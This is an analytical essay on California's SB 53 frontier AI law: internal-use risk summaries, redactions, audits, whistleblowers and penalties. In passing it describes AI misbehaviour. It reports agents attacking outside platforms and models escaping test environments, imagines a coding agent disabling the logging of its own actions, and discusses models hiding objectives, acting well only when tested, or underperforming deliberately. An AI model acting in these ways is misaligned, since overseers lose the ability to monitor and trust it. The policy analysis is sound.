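### Is launch day too late?

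Mowshowitz published his reading of the 5.2 card two days after the launch, and cheema's followed a day later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) came out four days after GPT-6.2 launched. Outsiders can evidently read these documents within days, but customers are already using the model by then. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't take back weights it has published.

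MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required the report before deployment. The final act added "or concurrently with". The change probably made little difference, since a rule with no minimum interval would have let a company publish the report minutes before launch.

A minimum interval of, say, 30 days would give outsiders time to find mistakes. Two days after releasing its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to correct several figures, and it added a credit for an outside group's contribution to a biology test. Customers could also prepare, security teams could patch their systems, and critics could press the company before the launch. But SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release, so the benefit would depend on whether the company cared about the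 criticism. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, which would require a different kind of law.

A 30-day wait would have taken up more than two-fifths of the 69 days between Anthropic's release of version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Rivals would get a month's notice of each launch, and people who wanted the model for defensive security work would also have to wait.

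Developers also keep changing models until shortly before release. METR's contribution to the 5.2 card covers its observations up to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the public could read it. METR had tested an early snapshot of the model, so a report published in September would have described something slightly different from what customers got. Under a 30-day rule, a company would have to freeze the model for a month, or publish early and correct the report later.

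A longer wait is easiest to justify when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with open weights or a model that reaches a company's highest danger tier. For other models, the Legislature could require a short notice of the main risk findings a week or two before launch, with the full card still due at launch. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it published a safety update on GPT-6 Astra before the release and left the details for the card.

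## What must companies tell the state about models they use internally?

A company may use its strongest model internally for months before customers get it, and some models never go on sale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Posting the papers didn't oblige OpenAI to publish a transparency report, because sharing a model's output without giving access to the model isn't deployment.

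Such a model can still do harm. Staff may use it without the filters that customers get, and it may have access to the company's code and computers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the act's provisions on internal use to growing concern that advanced AI systems will evade the controls placed on them. That concern became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, a California executive order described AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". In November, the governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

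### What the statute requires

Section 22757.12(d), which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. The developer must send the summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate".

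The duty covers only assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. Short descriptions of the act can obscure this limit. AGORA's synopsis refers to "catastrophic risk assessments" without mentioning internal use. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) omits only the word "internal", but that changes the meaning. If Alder, the invented company, studies whether customers could use its model to make a nerve agent, it summarises the study in its public transparency report. If it studies whether its own coding agent could get around the company's monitoring, it sends the summary to Cal OES.

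Some assessments arguably belong in both the company's submission to the state and its public transparency report. A transparency report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that a company carried out under its framework, and the framework has to cover internal use. Read literally, this would require Alder to include the monitoring study in its transparency report if it later sells its coding agent. The text contains no exception for assessments of internal use. Alder would reply that the Legislature deliberately took those assessments out of public view in September 2025, which is a good argument about what legislators intended.

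The three-month interval is the default, and the act allows an alternative schedule. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* leaves out the alternative and describes quarterly filing as a fixed requirement that applies "even when nothing has changed". The act sets no date for the first summary. If the three months are counted from 1 January 2026, a company on the default schedule would have had to file around the start of April, then in July and October.

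The act gives almost no instructions about what internal-use summaries must contain. For transparency reports, it separately lists the results of assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it lists neither for internal-use summaries. A document that left out an assessment's conclusion would hardly be a summary of it, but a company could probably omit who did the testing and perhaps even the model's name.

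A company can't legally mislead Cal OES, since the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers unpublished statements. But the company writes the summary of its assessment itself and can leave out a good deal without misleading anyone. The act doesn't expressly let Cal OES demand the full assessment. It also doesn't require the company to keep that assessment, because the rule about retaining unredacted text for five years applies only to documents that a company publishes.

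### What if a company makes no assessment?

"Any assessment" most naturally means whatever assessments exist, so a company that made none has nothing to summarise. The act doesn't require the company to report that it made none, so if Cal OES receives nothing, it can't tell whether the company had nothing to send or ignored the law.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Carnegie Endowment misdescribes this duty as sending "an assessment of any catastrophic risks" that internal use creates. That wording would close the gap in the statute by requiring every large developer to look for risks.

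A company must submit a summary even if its assessment finds little risk, because the statute's section on how Cal OES receives the summaries refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk. Informal judgments are harder to classify, but if three engineers spend an hour discussing whether an agent could escape and write nothing down, a court probably wouldn't call that an assessment.

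A company must keep any promises it makes about internal use in its framework, which narrows the gap. If Alder promises to assess every model before more than 100 employees use it, Alder must carry out each assessment and then summarise it for Cal OES.

But if Alder promises to assess internal use only "where appropriate", it might go a year without assessing or filing anything. OpenAI's framework covers internal evasion of oversight "in some cases", and xAI's June framework has no separate passage on internal use. The companies with the vaguest frameworks therefore have the most freedom to file nothing, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice because the filings are confidential.

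SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either. Running a model in a test environment probably qualifies, since the company's own staff are operating it, and the Governor's list of incidents shows that a model being tested can reach someone else's computers. A model that only outside evaluators use is harder to classify, because giving it to them isn't deployment, but their work isn't clearly internal use by the developer. The duty covers only frontier models, so a company can leave out an agent it distilled with fewer than 10^26 operations, however much access that agent has.

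### How long is a reasonable schedule?

The act sets no maximum interval, and it doesn't expressly let Cal OES reject a schedule. Suppose Alder finishes an assessment on 10 January 2027 and finds that its new coding agent can sometimes turn off the logging of its own actions. Alder keeps using the agent internally, fixes the problem in the summer and releases the model on 1 September.

| Alder's schedule | Cal OES gets the summary | Days after the assessment |
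|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of each assessment | By 24 January 2027 | 14 at most |
| Every three months, from 1 January | 1 April 2027 | 81 |
| Every six months, from 1 January | 1 July 2027 | 172 |
| Every year, on 1 January | 1 January 2028 | 356 |

Under the yearly schedule, Cal OES would learn about the danger four months after customers got the model. That would defeat the purpose of a separate duty for internal use, so a yearly interval looks hard to defend for a company that releases several models a year. Alder could point out that it only has to review its framework annually, but frameworks change much more slowly than models.

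A six-month schedule is easier to defend, particularly if the company reports sooner when the facts change. The phrase "with written updates, as appropriate" may require those earlier reports, but it is unclear whether the updates are to the summary or only to the schedule. The two-week schedule in the table would probably be lawful and more useful than the default, because it follows events at the company. But under it, a company that makes no assessments would never reach a due date.

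### What happens to a summary at Cal OES?

Companies submit their summaries through a secure online portal, which developers and members of the public also use to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's public page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* leads to the portal and belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees. For internal-use summaries, the page only quotes the statutory duty. It provides no template and no guidance on length, detail, or how long a reasonable schedule may be, although the form inside the portal may require more information.

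The act requires Cal OES to protect the summaries from unauthorised access and to show them only to "personnel with a specific need to know". It also exempts them from the California Public Records Act, under which journalists and others can normally request documents from state agencies. Reports of critical safety incidents have the same exemption, but the act gives Cal OES more to do with them:

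| | Critical safety incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review it? | Yes | The act doesn't say |
| May Cal OES send it to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government? | Yes | The act doesn't say |
| Does it feed into Cal OES's yearly report? | Yes, in anonymised and aggregated form | No |
| Can the public get it through a records request? | No | No |

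Cal OES could therefore lawfully receive a summary and never read it. It is less clear whether Cal OES could share one. The Legislature expressly permitted the sharing of incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, so a court might infer that it meant to withhold permission for the summaries. The court might instead decide that some people outside Cal OES have a need to know. The Attorney General's staff would have a strong claim because they would have to enforce the duty, while a legislator who wanted the summaries as background for a new bill would have a weaker one.

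Cal OES doesn't appear to have published how many summaries it has received, from whom or on what schedules. The act doesn't require it to, and the yearly reports that begin in January 2027 cover only critical safety incidents.

### Does Cal OES have the people for this?

Cal OES mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the duty to file these summaries suddenly makes the agency an important governing body for frontier AI. Newsom's proposed 2026–27 budget included two positions and $618,000 a year to set up both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee.

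Funding for SB 53 would have come late because California's budget year starts in July, six months after companies' duty to file began. Late amendments to the bill had also kept Cal OES's costs out of the fiscal analysis that legislators saw.

Cal OES should be able to keep up with the summaries. If Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all count as large frontier developers and file quarterly, it will get 28 a year, or about one every two weeks, which two people can read even with incident reports added. It is much harder to judge whether a company's tests could have caught an agent that was hiding something, and to know what to ask when a summary is vague.

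The state has tried to bring in that expertise from outside. In April 2026 the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit, advertised for a senior adviser to work full-time at Cal OES for at least a year, ideally starting in May. CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services* (2026) offered $190,000 to $220,000 and listed experience training and deploying frontier models as a preferred qualification. CCST, rather than the state, would employ the adviser. CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)* describes a wider program that also places senior fellows at Cal OES and the Department of Technology.

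Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Ziosi and others, now works at Cal OES. Two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing for expertise with the companies it oversees.

### Should the summaries be secret?

An honest account of an unreleased model can contain details that nobody should publish. If Alder publicly explains how its agent turned off the logs, it helps thieves and saboteurs find weak points in its monitoring. The explanation may also show competitors what Alder has built and how far ahead it is. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because an employee writing for a handful of officials can admit that a test was inconclusive without worrying about press coverage.

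The argument about candour is plausible, but no public evidence supports it, and secrecy makes such evidence hard to get. Alder's lawyers will also remember that the reader is the state, which can sue the company, so they may cut the same awkward sentence they would have cut from a public document.

The argument about dangerous details is stronger, but it doesn't require total secrecy. SB 53 already lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Legislature could also have required a redacted public version of each summary. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, which METR reviewed in October 2026, so a company can evidently disclose something about these matters.

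Secrecy also prevents customers, journalists and competitors from comparing the summaries, which removes most of the pressure that is supposed to make a disclosure law work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers transparency insufficient anyway, points out that the act provides only for private reports to government on internal use. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If only a few officials can read the summaries, that evidence reaches legislators indirectly at best.

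Cal OES could publish basic figures without exposing companies' secrets, such as how many companies filed, how often, and how many found a risk above their own thresholds. But with only about seven companies filing, these figures would give them little anonymity. If one reported that a model had escaped its controls, journalists would soon guess which company it was. A count of filings and a list of schedules would carry little risk and would at least show whether companies were complying.

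Reason Foundation, which broadly favours the law's narrow approach, worries that the filings will become a formality that improves nobody's understanding. It argues that to prevent this, Cal OES would have to analyse the information and share it usefully. This criticism seems right about the act's text, which doesn't require the analysis and makes the sharing difficult. It is less convincing about repetition, because routine filings become worthless mainly when nobody ever asks about them. A company that writes "no material change" four times a year has made four statements that it can be penalised for if they are materially false, and someone inside has to check before signing each one.

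Newsom's September order raised the possibility of independent checks on the risk assessments companies must file. An outside verifier could read a full assessment without publishing it, which would partly address the objection to secrecy. The November recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research inside companies, including recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

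The current reporting duty may largely miss the internal use of AI to speed up research. Faster research isn't in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the term covers only foreseeable paths to a single large disaster. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI, measure the acceleration carefully, and treat the result as a productivity finding that it doesn't have to send to Cal OES.

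## How can outsiders tell whether a company's statements are true?

Section 22757.12(f), which AGORA reproduces, lets a company redact parts of its frontier AI framework or transparency report when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full text for five years.

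Nobody approves a redaction in advance, and the company doesn't have to send the full text to anyone. It must keep that text, though, so the text should still exist if the Attorney General investigates.

Suppose one sentence in the framework of Alder, the invented company, requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, and the next names the software that enforces this and its settings. Alder replaces the second sentence with a note: "Details of access-control software, removed because they would help someone steal the weights." This redaction is almost certainly lawful. A thief could use the missing details, and a reader can still see what Alder has promised.

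Suppose that novices using Alder's new model completed 36% of the steps in a test of biological weapons skills, and Alder blacks out the number in its transparency report as a trade secret. That would be hard to justify, because the act specifically requires large developers to summarise the results of their assessments, and a rival can't build anything from a percentage. Alder could argue that the score shows competitors how capable its model is, but the same argument would justify hiding nearly any result. It would have a much better case for removing the test questions.

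It can be hard to judge whether a company is right to keep evidence secret. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". SB 53's redaction rule doesn't apply, because it covers documents that a company publishes to comply with the act, and METR published this one. In a transparency report, Anthropic's reason would easily justify withholding a training method, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold a bare measurement of risk. METR's table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss would be a good model for the descriptions of redactions that SB 53 requires.

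An outsider who has read the full text can judge the redactions properly. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the planned redactions. SB 53 doesn't require a company to give anyone access to the unredacted text.

Alder could more easily withhold the score by leaving it out. A transparency report only has to contain summaries, so Alder could just write that novices "made some progress." Because that isn't a redaction, Alder wouldn't have to explain it. The redaction rule therefore mostly affects companies that write detailed documents.

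### False and misleading statements

A vague summary can still break the law if it misleads people. SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. If a smaller frontier developer voluntarily publishes a framework and lies about following it, only the first ban applies, but the lie would probably violate that ban.

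The act doesn't define "materially". Misreporting a test score by a tenth of a point is probably not a material error, but claiming that outside experts tested a model for biological risks when nobody did almost certainly is.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The statement has to meet both conditions. Suppose Alder announces that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, and this turns out to be false:

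| What Alder knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests had found no benefit; a better study later found one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chief executive sincerely believed it, but nobody had run a test | Yes | No | No |
| Its own testers had reported a large benefit to the executives | No | No | No |
| It had tested the model only with filters on, then published the weights without them | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably not |

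Actual safety claims are usually less clear-cut. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

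The exception would probably protect Anthropic. METR found the argument inadequate, which is different from finding the conclusion false. Anthropic had also given METR non-public materials to check the argument, and METR expected it to revise the public report. A company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to share such materials or revise its report. Anthropic's case would be weaker if its own researchers had warned beforehand that the survey was worthless and executives had cited it anyway.

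When informed people disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is probably also hard to show that either answer was unreasonable. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

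The ban on false statements is most useful against invented tests and hidden results, but it does little about vague claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The Attorney General will struggle to prove such claims false. The ban also doesn't apply when a company says nothing, although the act separately requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public arose from the Hugging Face attack.

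### Whistleblowers

Alder's testers know what they told its executives, but outsiders can rarely find out. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

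A covered employee may report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists aren't on the list. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

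Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and must share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly figures on the employee reports it has reviewed.

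In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism has some merit. At Alder, the person who runs the biological weapons test is covered. An engineer on the training team who happens to see that someone changed the results probably isn't, and neither is a contractor who helped run the test.

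The engineer still has some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves that law, including the right of other employees to report violations of the act. If the altered results made Alder's transparency report false, the engineer could report that as a violation. But if the engineer thinks Alder is lawfully releasing a dangerous model, the general law offers much less protection than SB 53 gives the tester. Many dangers break no law because SB 53 sets no safety standard.

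### Outside assessors without an audit requirement

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or any other outside assessment.

Voluntary arrangements have partly filled this gap, and METR has done much of the outside assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not participate, and SB 53 did not require them to.

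In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

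They also found that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on redacted documents, because the remaining text can give too favourable an impression even if each redaction is justified.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

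Anthropic then went further, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

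Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison in September, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas any authority METR has depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

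Gyges is right about authority, and the October terms don't change that. The charge about independence is harder to assess. METR has shown by criticizing Anthropic that it will publish unwelcome findings, but we can't tell from those criticisms whether a more independent reviewer would have been harsher.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and notice if an evaluator is being too friendly to a company. METR's November assessment shows how difficult this is. METR saw far more than it had for the October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

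### California's 2026 audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation" framework, although WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

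SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing a designation by 1 January 2028. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. It must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. In July, the bill was still about a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the enacted text has no such commission.

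The other bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor can't have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, and it can't assess its own work. It also can't assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at that company during the previous 12 months.

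The audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, if the audit covers them, and which evidence the auditor couldn't see. Those are the facts that outsiders most want to know about an SB 53 framework. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either to publish it.

| Law | Main provision | Key date | Must the developer or operator have an audit? |
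|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers describe their use of outside assessors | 1 January 2026 | No |
| SB 813 | The state sets up a way to designate expert auditors | By 1 January 2028 | No |
| AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet independence rules | 1 January 2029 | No |

AB 1405 may still affect the embedded assessors. If METR checked whether Anthropic was following its SB 53 framework, that would probably be a covered audit, because state law requires Anthropic to follow the framework. METR would then have to register starting in 2029, and the social ties that Gyges describes would become a legal question. A review of a voluntary risk report probably wouldn't be a covered audit.

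SB 813 gives companies one reason to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. That incentive seems modest for a company that expects an audit to reveal problems.

The Legislature has been willing to require audits elsewhere. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe SB 1119, signed the day after the two audit bills, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbot operators. California does not require an outside check on whether a frontier developer follows its own plan for preventing a catastrophe.

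### Can tests prove that a model is safe?

Even a compulsory audit might not establish everything outsiders want to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testers who only observe a model's behaviour can't show that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that has one but behaves well whenever it recognises a test will have the same test record as a model that doesn't.

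Suppose Alder initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes its test. If half of models with hidden objectives would fail, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.6%. If only a tenth would fail, a pass lowers it only to 4.5%. If such models always recognise the test and behave well during it, the chance stays at 5% however many times Alder repeats the test.

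Examining a model's internal activity can help outsiders check a company's statements. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside evaluators usually lack the access needed to use probes, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that these techniques aren't yet mature enough to be relied on alone. They propose limiting the weight that laws give to evidence from a model's behaviour, and expanding the access that companies already grant voluntarily so that it includes internal evidence.

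They compare the access that each law's accepted evidence assumes with the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. Of the seven main laws and policies they examine, only SB 53 gets their worst rating, "red". This seems too harsh, since SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach and summarise whatever assessments it made. It doesn't require the company to prove that its model has no hidden objective, or to provide evidence from inside the model. They rate whether the underlying claim can be verified, not whether a company has satisfied the law, but their rating still assumes that SB 53 demands evidence it doesn't require. They also wrongly suggest that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, when it has its own.

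Much of what SB 53 covers is also easier to test than hidden objectives. Giving expert help with a nerve agent, for example, is a capability, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability. It is harder to show that a model lacks one, because the model might underperform on purpose.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest where SB 53 deals with models that evade control or get around oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes it a main claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of its training processes and an alignment assessment. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the overall risk was low mostly because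 the models' capabilities were limited, roughly as Seth and Sankarapu would have predicted, but that reason will become less reassuring as the models improve.

The rating also assumes the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. METR's staff at Anthropic now have more access, and OpenAI has brought in a company that specialises in models' internal workings. But these arrangements are voluntary and cover only two developers.

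The limits of testing also matter for the ban on false statements. If Alder runs the best tests available and reports that it "found no sign" of a hidden objective, that statement is true even if the model has one. Announcing that the model has no hidden objective would go beyond the evidence, and Alder would have a harder time persuading a court that the claim was reasonable.

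## What counts as a violation, and what does it cost?

A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 can owe California up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a company that does any of the following:

- fails to publish, or send to the state, a compliant document that the act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act bans
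- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The first item covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. A company can violate it by publishing nothing or an incomplete document, such as a framework that leaves out one of the ten required topics.

A company can defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. The other three items have no such exception, so an honest mistake is still a violation. The mistake should lead to a lower penalty, because the amount depends on "the severity of the violation", but the act doesn't explain how to judge severity. California's antitrust law, which has the same $1 million ceiling, lists factors for courts to consider: the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, and the number of violations, according to Public.Law's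 *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*.

The penalty clause leaves out some of the act's duties. A company that skipped its yearly framework review, or threw away the unredacted text it must keep for five years, wouldn't clearly owe a penalty unless it had committed to that duty in its framework. The clause also leaves out retaliation against whistleblowers, so the employee has to sue. AGORA's text of the act allows the court to award attorney's fees and to order the company to stop retaliating before the case is decided. That order stays in force while the company appeals.

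Only the Attorney General can sue for the $1 million penalty. Watchdog groups, customers and city attorneys can complain about a violation but can't sue over it. This spares companies from conflicting lawsuits, but it also means that a violator pays no penalty if the Attorney General's office is too busy to sue or isn't convinced that it should.

### What about smaller developers?

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a frontier model, releases it without a transparency report, and falsely claims that outside experts tested it for biological risks. The start-up would have broken two of the act's rules but would owe no penalty under that section.

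The Attorney General could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order the company to change its conduct.

The start-up would object that the Legislature deliberately spared small companies from penalties, and that the Attorney General was reimposing those penalties through another law. The Attorney General would have the better argument, because SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law" and its penalty clause restricts only the penalty "described in this section". No court appears to have decided the point. The false claim about outside experts would probably be deceptive even if SB 53 didn't exist, so the start-up's objection matters mostly for the missing report.

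The Unfair Competition Law is useful against large developers too, because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. It doesn't expressly let a court order a company to correct a report or install a promised safeguard.

### How many violations is one bad report?

SB 53 sets the maximum penalty "per violation" but doesn't say how to count violations. Suppose Alder, the invented company, publishes a single system card for three new frontier models on 1 March 2027. The card leaves out the results of Alder's biological weapons assessments for all three. Alder publishes a corrected version on 29 June, after the flawed one has been online for 120 days.

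| How a court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per document | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Per model | 3 | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Per day | 120 | $120 million | 24% |

Alder would argue for counting by document, since the clause penalises failure to publish "a compliant document" and Alder published one bad document. The Attorney General could answer that the duty to report arises each time a company deploys a new frontier model. The act lets a company put its report inside a larger document, but doing so shouldn't reduce three failures to one. Counting by model seems the better reading for transparency reports, but it doesn't work for a framework, which covers all of a company's models.

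Treating each day as a separate violation is harder to support. The report is due before or when the company deploys the model, so the violation looks complete on that date. The Legislature also knew how to write a daily rule but did not put one in SB 53. In the neighbouring chapter of the code, on AI-generated content, it made each day of noncompliance "a discrete violation" with a penalty of $5,000 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). The Attorney General's best reply is that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and that without a daily penalty, a company that has missed the deadline has little reason to hurry.

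A court could also consider the 120 days when it judges severity. That would move Alder's penalty closer to the maximum but would not raise the maximum.

The same conduct can also break several rules. If Alder commits to a test in its framework, skips it, and then states in its system card that it ran the test, it has violated its framework and made a false statement. The card may also be a non-compliant document. The act doesn't prevent the Attorney General from seeking a penalty for each violation, though Alder would argue that it was being penalized three times over the same test.

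### Is $1 million enough to deter anyone?

The Legislature lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million shortly before it passed the bill. The leading developers earn far more than the $500 million revenue threshold. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in The Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher writes that Anthropic was reportedly nearing revenue of $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Gallagher concludes that the penalty does little to deter companies from weakening or ignoring their commitments.

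The penalty looks even smaller next to the cost of a delay. Suppose a new model will bring in $1 billion a year, and the company needs two more weeks to finish a safeguard that its framework requires. Waiting would cost about $38 million in revenue. Releasing on time without the safeguard would cost at most $1 million in penalties if a court counts one violation. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the full amount, the expected penalty is $250,000. Unlike New York's similar law, SB 53 doesn't raise the maximum for a second offence.

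A small fine also does little to keep a company honest in its testing. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but it might lead another company to do so.

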